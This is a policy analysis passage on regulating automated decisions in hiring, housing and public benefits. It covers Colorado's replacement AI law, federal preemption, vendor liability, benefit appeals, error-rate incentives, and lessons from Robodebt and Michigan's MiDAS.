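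A law that only requires a person to be involved may change little, because reviewers often defer to the software or lack time to check it.

### What is left of Colorado's law

Colorado passed the first broad American law on these systems in 2024. It required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Technology companies warned that it would drive business from the state, and its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News (2026) that it had been "pretty aggressive". In May 2026, before the law took effect, legislators replaced it by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The new law drops the duty of care, impact assessments and risk-management programmes, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*.

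The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) still gives people protections they mostly lack elsewhere in the country. A company must tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them, such as whether they get a job or a flat. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe it in plain language and explain what part the software played. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review, but the company has to provide one only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law sets a good standard for that review. The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence, have the power to change the decision and not simply default to the computer's answer.

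The Colorado law leaves out many of the people at greatest risk. It excludes fraud prevention and routine scheduling. It covers work only where there is, or may be, an employer-employee relationship, so it does not cover a delivery driver whom an app treats as a contractor. It lists public benefits among the decisions it covers, but applies to a "person doing business in Colorado", which may not include a state agency. It also exempts most decisions by organisations subject to the federal health-privacy law, which include Medicaid programmes.

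Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, companies will usually have 60 days to correct a violation before he can sue. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, enough for less than half a full-time post. EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that people cannot sue a company themselves.

California's new privacy rules start on the same day (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They cover decisions about independent contractors as well as employees, but apply only to businesses subject to the state's privacy law, not to the agencies that run benefits.

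### Cost, delay and lost automation

The most detailed objections are to the rules that Colorado's attorney general has drafted to implement the law. According to Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), the August draft would give a company 45 days to complete a human review. The reviewer would work without help from the software and, where feasible, be independent of whoever made the first decision.

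Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that this would be slow and extremely costly for firms that make thousands of decisions. He says small companies might abandon AI tools, including some that reduce human bias. In October, he added in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that the state had not estimated the costs, and he asked for at least 12 months to prepare after the final rules appear.

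He is right that the state should estimate the costs, but they depend on how many people ask for a review and may be modest. If a company rejects 10,000 applicants, 5 percent of them ask, and each review takes an hour at $40, the reviews would cost $20,000, or $2 per rejected applicant. A landlord with one small building would have few reviews to do but might have nobody independent to do them, so an exception for small firms would be reasonable.

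The Chamber also wants the rules to say that "threshold-based eligibility checks" generally fall outside the law, which would do more harm. Such a check compares a person's recorded income with a limit, and many of the wrongful Medicaid denials came from software that had the correct income but applied the wrong limit. EPIC and two other consumer groups are pressing the attorney general for stronger rules.

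### Federal pressure on the states

State laws may not last. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay Colorado's law. Congress rejected a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025, but that December President Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court.

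Two draft bills in Congress, neither of them enacted, would limit state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one from a Republican and a Democrat in the House. It would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That might threaten Colorado's duties on developers but leave those on landlords and employers in place. The Senate draft would override state AI laws in exchange for a federal duty of care on AI companies, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

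The federal government has also stepped back from disparate-impact cases. An executive order of April 2025 made them a low priority for federal agencies, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own rules against disparate impact in programmes it funds. Tenants and job applicants can still bring such claims themselves, but people on Medicaid and pupils in state schools mostly can't, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals may not sue over disparate racial impact under the law that covers federally funded programmes. Enforcement in those programmes therefore depends almost entirely on federal agencies.

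### Limits on vendors' contracts

A vendor's contract can shift the cost of its mistakes to customers. For example, a screening company might require landlords to pay any damages it owes for discrimination. Colorado's new law voids such clauses and requires courts in discrimination cases to divide the fault between the developer and the company that used the software. A developer is liable only if the customer used the product in a way the developer intended, advertised or configured. On facts like those in the CoreLogic case, the applicant would first have to prove discrimination under state law. The court would then have to decide how much of the fault lay with the developer for offering a 99-year search.

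The clause does not cover other failures, such as software that ignores diabetes when it calculates care hours. The contract itself would have to cover those, as TechTonic Justice recommends. Vendors can fairly reply that states write the eligibility policy and often change it late, and a company that must bear more risk will probably charge more.

Another proposal is that the public should own the code. Federal rules already require this for most custom software that states build with federal Medicaid money, but states still depend on Deloitte.

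### Payment during an appeal

*Goldberg* requires a hearing before welfare stops, and federal rules for SNAP and Medicaid let people keep their benefits during an appeal if they ask in time. In Arkansas, this protected the care hours of Ethel Jacobs and Bradley Ledgerwood. The rules have two large gaps. People must ask before the cut takes effect, often within about ten days of the letter. SNAP payments also continue only until the current approval period ends, so a family that loses SNAP over a missed recertification interview gets nothing while it appeals.

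Colorado's August draft would also require private companies to suspend an adverse decision "where possible" during a review. The Chamber of Commerce objects that a landlord can't leave a lease undecided for 45 days. That objection is reasonable for a flat other people want to rent, but weaker for a benefit or a debt.

Suppose 1,000 people appeal against losing $200 a month and each appeal takes three months. Continuing their benefits during the appeals would cost the agency $600,000. If 400 of them win, the agency owed them $240,000 of that anyway, and it can try to recover the other $360,000. But claimants who are unsure of their case may give up the payments because they fear having to repay them.

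### Counting wrongful denials

From 2002, Congress paid states $48 million a year in bonuses for running food aid well, including $6 million for states with the lowest or most improved error rates in denying or ending aid. It abolished the bonuses in 2018. The new charge on states depends only on payment errors, not on wrongful denials.

Counting wrongful denials in that rate would reverse the incentive. In the earlier example, a state that paid 1,000 households $200 a month could reduce its errors either by refusing all 100 complicated cases or by checking them properly.

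| | Refuse all 100 | Check all 100 properly |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benefits paid | $180,000 | $192,000 |
| Payment errors | $10,600 | $10,600 |
| Benefits wrongly refused | $12,000 | $0 |
| Error rate under the present rule | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| Error rate counting wrongful denials | 11.8% | 5.5% |

The last row adds the $12,000 to both the errors and the total the state should have paid. Refusing everyone would now put the state in the highest band and cost it $27,000 a month.

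States could object that wrongful refusals are hard to measure. A refused applicant's file often lacks the document that would show whether she qualified, so reviewers would have to contact her and help her find it. This can be done, because the Department of Labor already has states investigate a sample of refused unemployment claims. States might also cheat, so federal reviewers would need to recheck a sample of refusals themselves. In 2017, Virginia and Wisconsin each paid about $7 million to settle claims that they had hidden food-aid payment errors to win bonuses.

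### Would these rules have stopped income averaging?

Income averaging failed in Michigan and in Australia, and its flaw is simple enough to make it a good test of the proposals.

| Remedy | Step at which it acts | Would it have stopped averaging? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on claims with known weekly pay | Before launch | Probably, if a failed test blocked the launch |
| Human review | Between the flag and the decision | Only if the reviewer obtained weekly payslips |
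| No collection during a protest | After the bill | No, but it would have protected people who protested |

The agency behind Robodebt could have cheaply tested the software on 500 past claimants whose weekly pay it had already confirmed. The software's method of averaging pay would have failed that test. But a test helps only if somebody has the power to act on the result, and Robodebt went ahead despite a warning from the government's own lawyers.

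Human review has a poor record here, as Michigan's reversals of findings that staff had helped make showed. A reviewer who sees only the average cannot tell that it is wrong. The right to rerun a decision with different facts would have let claimants expose the fault themselves, but only if they used it, and only after they had received a bill.

A pause in collection would have let Grant Bauserman keep his tax refund, but the far larger number of people who never protested would have needed a rule barring the state from collecting any debt based only on an average.

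The new laws might not apply to systems like Robodebt and MiDAS. The AI Act lists systems that reclaim benefits, but its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, such as Robodebt's income averaging. Colorado's exemption for fraud prevention would probably have exempted MiDAS. The GDPR is not limited to particular techniques, so it could have applied to the findings MiDAS made alone, though perhaps not to those in which staff had some part. The Royal Commission's proposal would have let outside experts examine the rules of both systems, and an expert who read that Robodebt divided a year's pay by 26 could have seen the problem before the first letter was sent.
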